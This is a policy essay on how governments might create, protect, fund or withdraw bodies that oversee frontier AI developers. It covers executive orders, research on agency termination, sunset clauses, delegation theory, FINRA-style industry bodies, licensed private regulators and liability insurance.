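President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to federal departments, but one part (reproduced on govinfo) directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, very powerful models. The companies had to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to cover biological weapons, software attacks and the model's ability to copy itself. These duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

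A president can't order private companies to hand over information without a statute, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping industry ready for national defence. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes how the Commerce Department then proposed to collect the companies' reports by extending its existing surveys of the defence industry.

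Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of a new order (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever obstructed the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). There was little to undo because the reporting rule was still only a proposal. To repeal a finished regulation, an agency normally has to publish its plan, take comments and give reasons.

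Developers no longer had to report to the government what they were building, but Trump left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could order the same reports again without asking Congress. The Commerce Department's testing centre also continued, under a new name.

On the delegation account, this was a proper withdrawal. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so voters had unusually clear notice, although it was one promise among many. The withdrawal is more worrying on the basic-power account, because officials still had to protect people from dangerous models but now depended on what developers chose to show them. Trump's order of June 2026 kept this disclosure voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with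 each model, rather than the final limit of 30.

### How often public bodies end

Government agencies may be less permanent than many people assume. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, compared the bodies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of the earlier group, about 15 per cent, had gone. This seemed to confirm that agencies last for ever, but the comparison could not count any body that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it could have missed many closures.

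Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by recording when each agency began and ended. He found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies founded from 1946 onwards had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 per cent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although the figure in Lewis's own article is 62 per cent. He did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger one.

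Lewis then estimated what changes an agency's risk of ending in a given year:

- An agency that Congress had created by statute ran about half the risk of one that the executive had set up.
- A president from a different party than the founding president raised the risk by about two thirds.
- The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress.
- It more than tripled when one party had founded the agency while in full control and the other party now had full control.

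Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being terminated peaks about five years after it starts work. The American testing centre for AI dates from late 2023 and has no statute of its own, so it will reach that age around the 2028 presidential election. The finding is only a rough guide to the centre's prospects, because Lewis left research institutions and very small offices out of the data.

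The government seldom gave up a power when it closed an agency. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Bureau of Mines was less typical because it lost most of its functions as well as its staff.

#### Britain

A British government with a majority can abolish almost any public body, including those its rivals created. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They counted 420 endings, or about 7 per cent of the bodies in an average year, against just under 4 per cent in Lewis's data. Part of the gap comes from their wider definition of an ending, which included mergers and splits. Regulators were about half as likely to be ended in a given year as bodies that represented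 consumers and other groups.

Greasley and Hanretty were surprised to find that a change of governing party made no detectable difference to whether regulators survived. Perhaps each party spares the other's regulators because it expects to lose office one day. The researchers also suggest that regulators may follow a new government's wishes closely enough to be left alone. If regulators survive for that reason, their survival is weak evidence of independence.

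*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) reached a different result for Britain's executive agencies, which mostly deliver services. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the press was paying attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements performed no better. This weakens the case for making mandates easy to withdraw so that the public can get rid of bad bodies, because ministers closed agencies often but don't seem to have singled out the bad ones.

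### Taking part of the job, or the money

A government can also keep a body and remove some of its tasks. After Britain's 2010 election, the press reported that the new coalition might abolish the Food Standards Agency. Ministers kept it but took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food matches its label. Three years later, investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. Greasley and Hanretty note that the National Audit Office and the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. An AI testing office could lose part of its job in the same way if, for instance, ministers let it keep testing for biological weapons risks but moved cyberattack testing to an intelligence agency. Even if both bodies were competent, neither might check whether a model could help someone attack a virus laboratory's computers.

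Cutting a body's budget requires even less explanation. The Federal Reserve funds the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau up to a limit set by law. In July 2025 Congress cut that limit by almost half but left the bureau's legal duties unchanged. The Interstate Commerce Commission faced similar cuts before it closed. According to Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011), its staff fell from 600 to 302 in a year while the House and Senate disagreed about whether to abolish it or shrink it. They reached an agreement two days before the commission shut down.

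Suppose an AI office has enough engineers to test ten models a year thoroughly, and the legislature halves its budget. The office can test five models or test all ten badly. Few people outside will know which it has chosen, and its director has a reason to keep quiet, since a developer that knows the tests are shallow may take more risks. The legislature is entitled to control spending, so the cut itself is consistent with the delegation account. But the cut also withdraws part of the office's mandate, and voters can't judge that if it is hidden among thousands of budget items. James and colleagues found that agencies with more money of their own were somewhat less likely to be closed.

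### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause closes a public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which puts the burden on whoever wants to keep it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results, around a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews required under these laws took up a lot of legislators' time and led to the closure of few important agencies.

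Texas kept its system and reviews most agencies about every 12 years. By its own commission's count, the state has abolished around 40 agencies since the late 1970s and merged about 50 more. Some of them would have closed without a review, as more than half of the federal agencies Lewis studied did. The stronger argument for sunset reviews is that they force legislators to look at agencies they would otherwise ignore, and often to amend the laws governing those they keep.

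An expiry date also gives power to anyone who can block the vote to renew a body's mandate. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill renewing several agencies to press for unrelated measures, including limits on which toilets transgender people could use. The bill failed, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board that licenses the state's doctors.

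The Department of Homeland Security lost its authority to inspect security at chemical plants that terrorists might target in July 2023, when the law granting it expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Hardly anyone in Congress had decided that the plants no longer needed guarding, so it is hard to call the lapse a public decision to withdraw the authority.

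Calling a body temporary does not guarantee that it will end. In Lewis's data, agencies designed to be temporary had more than three times the usual risk of ending, but many of them had a single job to finish. Britain set up its telecoms regulator, OFTEL, as a temporary organisation in 1984. It became permanent and later turned into Ofcom, because the newly private market needed more regulation than ministers had expected (Christensen, Sitter and Sørensen, 2005, *Market Reform and Controversial Regulatory Administration*).

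For AI oversight, a sunset clause seems most useful on a strong and narrow power, such as an order against one model, where the danger may pass within weeks. Putting one on the whole body is riskier. A legislature that wants regular reviews could let the body continue for a year on its old terms if it doesn't vote in time, or renew the body's powers automatically unless someone objects, as the EU does with the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

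### When the voters decide

In November 2020, about 56 per cent of California voters approved Proposition 24, a privacy law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency writes and enforces rules on how companies use personal data, including some uses of automated decision-making, so its work also affects AI.

California's legislature cannot repeal a law passed by voter initiative unless voters approve the repeal or the initiative allows it. Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency, lets legislators amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose, so they could expand the agency's duties but not abolish it. The measure also guarantees the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The federal testing centre for AI has an allocation of the same size, but Congress can cut it in any budget.

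Few regulators get their authority so directly from the public. But voters had to accept or reject a measure of about 50 pages as a whole, and some who wanted the new privacy rights may have cared little about a new agency. The vote also has not protected the agency from pressure. When it drafted rules on automated decisions, Governor Gavin Newsom and a group of legislators pressed for narrower ones, and in 2025 its board cut the draft back considerably.

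Companies can use the ballot too. On the same day in 2020, Californians passed Proposition 22, which exempted drivers for apps such as Uber and Lyft from a law that would have treated many of them as employees. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign. The measure removed a whole industry from the authority of the state's labour regulators and required a seven-eighths vote in both legislative chambers for most amendments. Rules that make a law or body harder to change than ordinary law are called entrenchment, and they can protect regulators and companies from each other.

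In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot initiative on children's use of AI. The initiative did not address the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, but a developer could draft one that did. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so voters cannot directly create or close a federal body.

### Why a legislature might tie its own hands

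Making authority easy to withdraw fits the idea that it is only on loan, but can defeat the purpose of delegating it. *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), by the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone, explains this problem by distinguishing two reasons to delegate.

Legislators delegate decisions for two reasons. The first is efficiency. Legislators have little time and lack technical knowledge, so they let specialists fill in the details. The specialists should do what the legislators would have done, and legislators lose nothing by keeping the power to overrule them. The second reason is credibility. Legislators want people to believe a promise that will be tempting to break, so they give the decision to somebody who won't be tempted. People have little reason to believe the promise if legislators can quickly take the decision back.

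In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), Majone uses the example of public utilities. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it cannot move them, so politicians can please voters by holding prices below the company's costs. A company that foresees this won't lay the pipes, and no parliament can guarantee that the next one won't hold prices down. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so because investors didn't trust city governments to leave prices alone.

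In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001), Majone concludes that a regulator with this task should be a kind of trustee, with the fiduciary principle central to how it is run. He concedes that elected politicians can transfer their powers to a regulator but not their legitimacy.

A regulator that can't be overruled will sometimes disappoint the people who created it. Margaret Thatcher's government passed the law that set up a commission to award British television licences. In 1991, after she had left office, the commission refused a new licence to a broadcaster she admired. She wrote to the broadcaster's chairman that she was "heartbroken", and "only too painfully aware" that the legislation was hers.

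#### Do governments behave this way?

*Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) tested the credibility argument on 33 regulators of electricity, telecoms, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven European countries. Gilardi scored each regulator's legal independence from 0 to 1, using 21 questions such as how long its head serves, who can overturn its decisions and who controls its budget. A ministry that did the regulating itself scored 0.

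Economic regulators were much more independent, with scores averaging about 0.57, against about 0.28 for food and medicines regulators. Governments also gave regulators less independence in countries with more veto players, meaning parties or institutions that can block a change of policy. This fits the theory, because policy in those countries is already hard to reverse, so governments have less need of independent regulators to make their promises credible. Together these factors explained nearly half of the variation in independence. Exposure to international trade and investment, which Majone had expected to matter, made no difference.

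Majone also thought that credibility was as necessary in health and safety regulation as in market regulation, but Gilardi's results went against this. An AI safety body has more in common with a food or medicines regulator than with one that sets electricity prices, so governments may see little reason to insulate it. Yet the British and Swedish medicines regulators scored about 0.7, which shows that governments can choose to insulate such bodies. Gilardi measured only what the law provided, not how regulators behaved or whether anyone believed them.

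Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU law that gave powers to the Commission. He generally found more legal constraints on powers delegated for credibility than on those delegated for efficiency, although lawmakers who delegate for credibility ought to leave the Commission alone afterwards. Christensen and colleagues suspect that politicians often have less noble motives. They may insulate a regulator to bind the party that will replace them or to avoid blame for risky decisions, and an AI regulator could serve both purposes well.

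### What entrenchment is worth

Suppose a developer must decide now whether to install a safeguard that costs $60 million. (All figures are invented.) If the oversight body still exists in a few years, its inspectors will visit and have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the safeguard is missing. The penalty is $200 million. A developer that skips the safeguard can therefore expect to lose $100 million if the body survives and nothing if it doesn't. Its overall expected loss is $100 million multiplied by the body's chance of survival, so it will pay for the safeguard only if that chance exceeds 60 per cent.

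The safeguard would cost 60 and prevent 200 of expected harm to other people, a net gain of 140. If the body has a 50 per cent chance of survival, the developer won't install the safeguard. The legislature could raise that chance to 90 per cent by requiring a two-thirds vote to close the body, and the developer would then comply.

But the body might turn out to be bad, for example corrupt or so slow that it holds up useful medical research. If entrenchment keeps a bad body going for four extra years and the harm is 100 a year, the total harm is 400. If the chance that the body is bad is *p*, the expected harm is 400*p*. Entrenchment is worthwhile only if this is less than its benefit of 140, so *p* must be below 35 per cent.

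| Change to the example | Survival chance needed for compliance | Entrenchment pays if the chance of a bad body is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% |
| Inspectors detect 80% of missing safeguards | 37.5% | Not needed, since the developer already complies |
| The safeguard costs 80 | 80% | 30% |
| The safeguard prevents only 100 of harm | 60% | 10% |
| A bad body lasts two extra years | 60% | 70% |
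| A bad body costs 200 a year | 60% | 17.5% |

Better inspectors are the most attractive change in the table because they make the developer comply even when the body has only a 50% chance of surviving. The legislature can also still close the body.

The developer could also spend money on getting the body closed. If the body has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, skipping the safeguard costs the developer an average of 90 in penalties, so complying is cheaper. But if a lobbying campaign costing 20 would cut that chance to 30 per cent, the developer would pay 20 for the campaign and an average of 30 in penalties. The total of 50 is less than the safeguard costs. Developers therefore have more reason to lobby against a body that is easy to close.

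The case for entrenchment depends on how well a legislature would use its freedom to close bodies. The figure of four extra years is based on the assumption that, without entrenchment, a bad body would have been closed promptly. James and colleagues found no sign that British ministers singled out poor performers for closure. If legislators would close a bad AI regulator only half the time, entrenchment would extend its life by an average of two years instead of four, and would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad body was no more than 70 per cent.

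Few agencies are terminated quickly. At the average risk in Lewis's data, an agency has almost a 90 per cent chance of lasting three years, which is a long time in the life of an AI model. A developer therefore has more reason to bet that the rule will be revoked or the inspectors' budget cut than that the agency will be terminated. Biden's reporting duty, for example, ended while the Commerce Department continued. A legislature that entrenches the agency but leaves its rules and budget exposed may get the drawbacks of entrenchment without getting developers to comply.

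The model is also easy to abuse if it treats the yearly harm from a bad body as fixed. If the safeguard prevents an expected harm of 1,000, the net gain is 940, and the model favors entrenching the body even if it is certain to be bad. A bad body might approve the AI model that causes the disaster, so the yearly harm should rise with the stakes. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) adds that if the agencies that last longest are also the ones that presidents can't direct, each new president inherits a government that is harder to manage.

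### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote *Unelected Power* (2018) about when a democracy may insulate an agency from day-to-day politics. He doesn't think expertise is a good enough reason, because experts can advise elected politicians, who then decide. He thinks insulation requires a promise that politicians would struggle to keep.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions. The legislature must be able to specify the goal. The public's preferences must be fairly stable and concern a major social cost. There must be a commitment problem. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and there should be outside experts who can judge whether they do. The agency must not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or ones that shift political power. Legislators must be able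 to oversee it. Its officials must be able to win enough public esteem that they want to stick to their task.

An agency told to make frontier AI "safe and beneficial" would fail, because nobody could say whether it had met its goal and it would have to decide how much risk the public should bear. Tucker treats the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a case where Congress delegated too much. A general AI regulator would cover a wider field than the bureau does, with less settled public opinion behind it.

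A narrower agency would do better, such as one that only measures whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon and compares the result with a limit set by the legislature. Its goal is specific, and the legislature has already made the value judgement by writing the limit into the statute. The commitment problem also applies here, since a minister who wants a national company to launch before a foreign rival will be tempted to overlook a bad result.

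It is less clear whether preferences are stable. In his lecture slides *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) contrasts financial stability, where he thinks the public broadly agrees on the purpose, with environment policy, where it doesn't. American AI policy went from compulsory reports to none and then to voluntary testing in under three years, which looks more like environment policy. But those changes were about how much to burden developers, and no party has proposed that models should help people create a plague.

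The conditions about tools and oversight are the hardest to meet. Test methods change every year, and many of the people who could judge them work for the developers. Money and Banking describes a similar difficulty with bank regulators: there is no agreed measure of their goal, financial resilience, and most of their information is confidential. An AI agency would also have classified results, and legislators would have little to check if no catastrophe happened. They could partly solve this by giving a few members clearance to see the tests and paying a second laboratory to repeat some of them. Esteem is a different problem, because an inspector has to value it more than the salary a developer can offer her.

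Tucker also says that an insulated agency's policymakers need secure posts and should not have to ask politicians for money too often. They should decide by vote in a committee whose members serve long, staggered terms, and they should not be able to impose ruinous fines. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can probably offer secure posts only at a testing institute that gives no orders. It could also fund that institute for several years at a time.

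Congress could still close such an institute, and Tucker thinks it should be able to. But the statute should explicitly state any power to override an insulated agency, and politicians should have to use that power openly. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, explains that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object in public. Closing the institute by a recorded vote, rather than through a quiet budget cut, would meet that standard.

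Tucker would insulate an agency from political control only after a wide public debate. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), he argues that experts cannot settle in advance which questions are technical and which are political, because that is a political question too. Americans have hardly had that debate about AI, and they can't have it properly while the White House keeps its testing framework unpublished. In his slides, Tucker calls political control "sensible" where an agency cannot meet his conditions, which for now is the case with the power to license models or take them off the market.

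## Handing the task to an industry-funded body

Congress can no longer promise job security to officials who give orders to companies, and it seldom pays them what a frontier developer would. In 2026 several people proposed avoiding both problems by having a private organisation examine AI models at the industry's expense, under the supervision of a government agency. Most of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

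### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation whose staff don't work for the government. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation, and Congress first allowed brokers to form one in 1938. Joining is nominally voluntary, but federal law bars most firms from trading securities for the public unless they belong. More than 3,000 firms are members, and their fees fund FINRA's work.

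FINRA's staff draft rules and send them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which can approve or reject them. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any body like FINRA that it supervises (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage charged customers hidden fees. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a FINRA panel, which usually includes people from the industry, decides it. The panel can fine the brokerage, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion normally puts a firm out of business. The brokerage can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

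Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. The President appoints none of them. The SEC can remove a governor for wilful misconduct. If FINRA stopped enforcing the rules, the SEC could also take back the whole mandate by cancelling FINRA's registration, but that threat is hard to believe because nobody else is ready to examine 3,000 brokerages.

### The plans for AI

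Google published a version of this structure for AI in June 2026 and called it a "FARO". According to Thomas, Google's long-term aim was for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with a proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in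 computing.

In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reported praise from Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and from David Sacks, who had generally opposed licensing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise such bodies, but Thomas doubts it could judge whether a model helps someone make a virus.

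Thomas's own design is the most detailed. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's model testers into a supervising agency. Every American company with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have to join, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the work, including salaries of roughly $1 million a year for engineers.

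Developers would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. The supervisor would approve the budget and every rule, and would hear appeals. It could also veto new governors. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one itself. But only the board could remove a governor.

#### From a government plan to a private one

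Officials circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had not gone forward. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Chinese journalist 李's summary of The Information's later reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

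*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would operate without government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

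The White House accord of 29 September encouraged the signatories to meet and set standards. A week later, Vinh Nguyen predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Jay Clayton, head of the government's task force, would quietly let the companies go ahead. Clayton previously oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC. The public record up to early December shows no launch, and the commitments Stan lists from that month are for each company to carry out separately.

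Without a statute, an industry-funded body could bind only the companies that joined, and they could leave. Even A. John Simmons, who thinks that states lack the right to rule most of their citizens, could accept a voluntary body like this, but it would have no authority over Meta unless Meta joined. Rivals that agree to delay their products may also break competition law. Thomas suggests that the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement and exempt it from competition law. Federal departments could then choose to buy only from developers that met the agreed standards.

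### Why the government has to keep control

Under a 1935 law, if companies that mined two thirds of American coal agreed on working hours with unions representing more than half the miners, the whole industry had to comply. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let private people make rules for businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. Congress then passed a new law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

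Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may propose and advise, but a public body must be able to decide. The 2025 case about telephone subsidies also raised this issue, because a private company calculates how much money the subsidy fund needs. The justices upheld the arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

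Lower courts have disagreed about how much control a government agency must have over a private body. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check the rules against the statute but couldn't change them. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rule-making but objected to its enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

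Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, challenged FINRA's powers when FINRA tried to expel it in a fast-track proceeding. Alpine argued that it would be out of business before the SEC could review the case. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington agreed that expelling Alpine before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. One of the three judges would have halted the whole proceeding.

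This matters for an AI body because its most important order may be urgent. Suppose its examiners discover on a Friday night that a model is helping people break into hospitals. If they order the developer to withdraw the model at once, the developer can make Alpine's argument. The supervising agency would have to sign the order, so it would need its own experts on call. Thomas would leave such suspensions mainly to the supervisor. The private body would then do most of the examining, but the government would still have to act in an emergency.

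### Whose interests would it serve?

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Kahn collects several such complaints about FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, but FINRA had applied it to none in the first year. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but Bennett had less reason to exaggerate.

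Public agencies can have the same problem. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval for the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. A fair comparison is therefore between a private body and the public agency a country would actually get.

An AI body would find it harder than FINRA does to resist pressure from its members, because it would have so few of them. FINRA collects fees from thousands of brokerages, so one that threatens to withhold its fees has little leverage, but a frontier developer might be one of only six members. Thomas hopes to dilute the developers' influence by charging suppliers of computing power instead. But Google is both a large supplier and a developer, and the other two largest suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft, hold stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

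He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This seems right when a rule hurts one company more than the others. They are much less likely to want it when they would all gain from the same weakness, such as a short testing period, or from a rule that only newcomers find expensive. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that the three companies' standards authority would shut out open-model developers. Thomas would let the supervisor decide who has to join, so that the members couldn't set that requirement to suit themselves.

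Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. They suggest that industry money could pay for shared testing equipment but should not go to the people who define "safe". They would also have each company commit to providing both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in an agreement lasting several years, so that a company that disliked its results could not quietly withdraw either.

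### Licensed regulators, and one that loses its licence

Other proposals would have the state license several private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) turned it into a voluntary scheme for developers.

In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses the regulators, and each developer picks one. The regulator sets safety standards and audits the developer every year. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks courts handle such claims badly because people can misuse intelligence in almost any way, and a jury could call nearly any harm foreseeable.

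Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so under Ball's proposal they lose their protection from lawsuits if their regulator loses its licence for negligence. In a hypothetical case, a lenient regulator called Keel has certified two developers, Aster and Brook. Someone uses Brook's model to attack a hospital, and patients die. The commission investigates and finds that Keel's auditors knew Brook had switched off its monitoring for misuse but did nothing, so it revokes Keel's licence. Both Brook and Aster lose their protection, although Aster did nothing wrong. They can keep selling their models, but they face the ordinary risk of lawsuits until another regulator certifies them.

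A legislature would have to decide whether the patients' families could then sue Brook over an attack that happened while Brook was still certified. Revoking the licence would do nothing for the families if they couldn't sue, but letting them sue might also expose Aster to claims about years when it had believed it was protected.

Whether the shared penalty deters anyone depends on how often the commission uses it. Suppose choosing Keel over a stricter regulator saves Aster $4 million a year, and losing protection would cost Aster $50 million. Aster will avoid Keel only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 8 per cent.

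The commission may also be reluctant to revoke a large regulator's licence. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, only four big auditors remained. Three years later prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three. If Keel had certified most of the industry, the commission would hesitate for the same reason.

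Still, a state that licenses several regulators can withdraw one mandate while the others carry on, which it can't do with a single body like FINRA. But Ball's commission would need some redesign, because he wants Congress to appoint some of its members, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that people whom Congress appoints may not enforce federal law.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has gone furthest. A 2026 law lets a state department approve up to five such organisations in a pilot scheme, and their certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it. A California bill closer to Ball's plan failed. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. In all these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its own examiner, which is the article's main criticism.

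### Insurers as inspectors

The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a model's risk loses its own money. Insurers can also have more reason than their customers to prevent harm. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. That added protection benefits a company that insures the whole street, but not the owner who paid for the fireproofing. An insurer of several AI developers would likewise gain if one of them shared a useful safety technique with the others.

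Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if the law made each developer partly liable for the others' catastrophes, developers might form their own mutual insurer, as many big American law firms have. The developers would then have a financial reason to watch one another.

Insurers don't yet seem ready for this task. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and its providers still lack a good way to check such things. Insurers including AIG have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

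The worst disasters are also too large for an insurer to cover in full. If a policy pays up to $5 billion and a catastrophe does $500 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them regularly for taking the risk. If a disaster of a defined kind happens, they lose what they put in, but no more.

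Compulsory insurance would also give private insurers a new kind of power. If a developer needs cover to operate, an insurer that refuses to provide it is in effect refusing a licence, perhaps without giving reasons. The state could act as insurer of last resort, but its officials would then have to assess the model themselves.

### Power that the public may not hand over

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that governments have no right to give some of their work to private organisations, even ones that would do it well. She builds on Kant's argument that one person's private judgement cannot settle what another person owes. No contract covers every case, so when a company runs a prison or a welfare office, its staff have to fill the gaps, and in doing so they decide as private people what prisoners or claimants are entitled to. In Cordelli's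 view, a state that privatises enough of its work moves back towards the lawless condition that Kant thought everyone had a duty to leave.

In her view, a vote to privatise doesn't solve this. Officials can act in the public's name partly because they belong to a public system with shared rules and purposes, and a contractor is outside that system. Suppose an AI body's rule requires "adequate" protection against jailbreaks, and an examiner finds that 2 per cent of attempts succeed. If the examiner decides that this is adequate, they have decided how much risk other people must live with.

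Defenders of the FINRA model can reply that the supervisor approves the rules and hears appeals, so a public official makes the final decision. That safeguard works only if the official can form her own opinion. The SEC would have to rely on an AI body's answers to most technical questions, whereas Thomas's supervisor would have its own testers.

Another reply is that someone acts for the public because of her duties, regardless of who pays her. The law could require private examiners to give reasons, treat similar companies alike and disclose their investments. This reply is persuasive for an examiner who measures a model against a limit the legislature has set, but much less so for a board that chooses the limit, because fair procedures don't give its members any right to choose for everyone else. Cordelli's argument therefore seems to rule out private control over how much risk is acceptable,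 but not private testing.

### Independent of whom?

Thomas's main argument for a private board is that the President can't dismiss it. He thinks that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a supervising agency will follow the party in power no matter where Congress puts the agency, so any independence has to come from the board.

The courts limit this arrangement by requiring a public supervisor with real control, and the President can fire that supervisor's leaders. A president who wanted to help a friend's company could tell the supervisor to reject a strict rule, cut the budget or overturn a penalty on appeal. Thomas would require reasons for changes to rules and let courts review disputes, which would slow the president down but wouldn't always stop him. The board's independence would mostly protect its staff, who could keep testing. If the statute let them publish their results, the President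 couldn't silence them by firing them.

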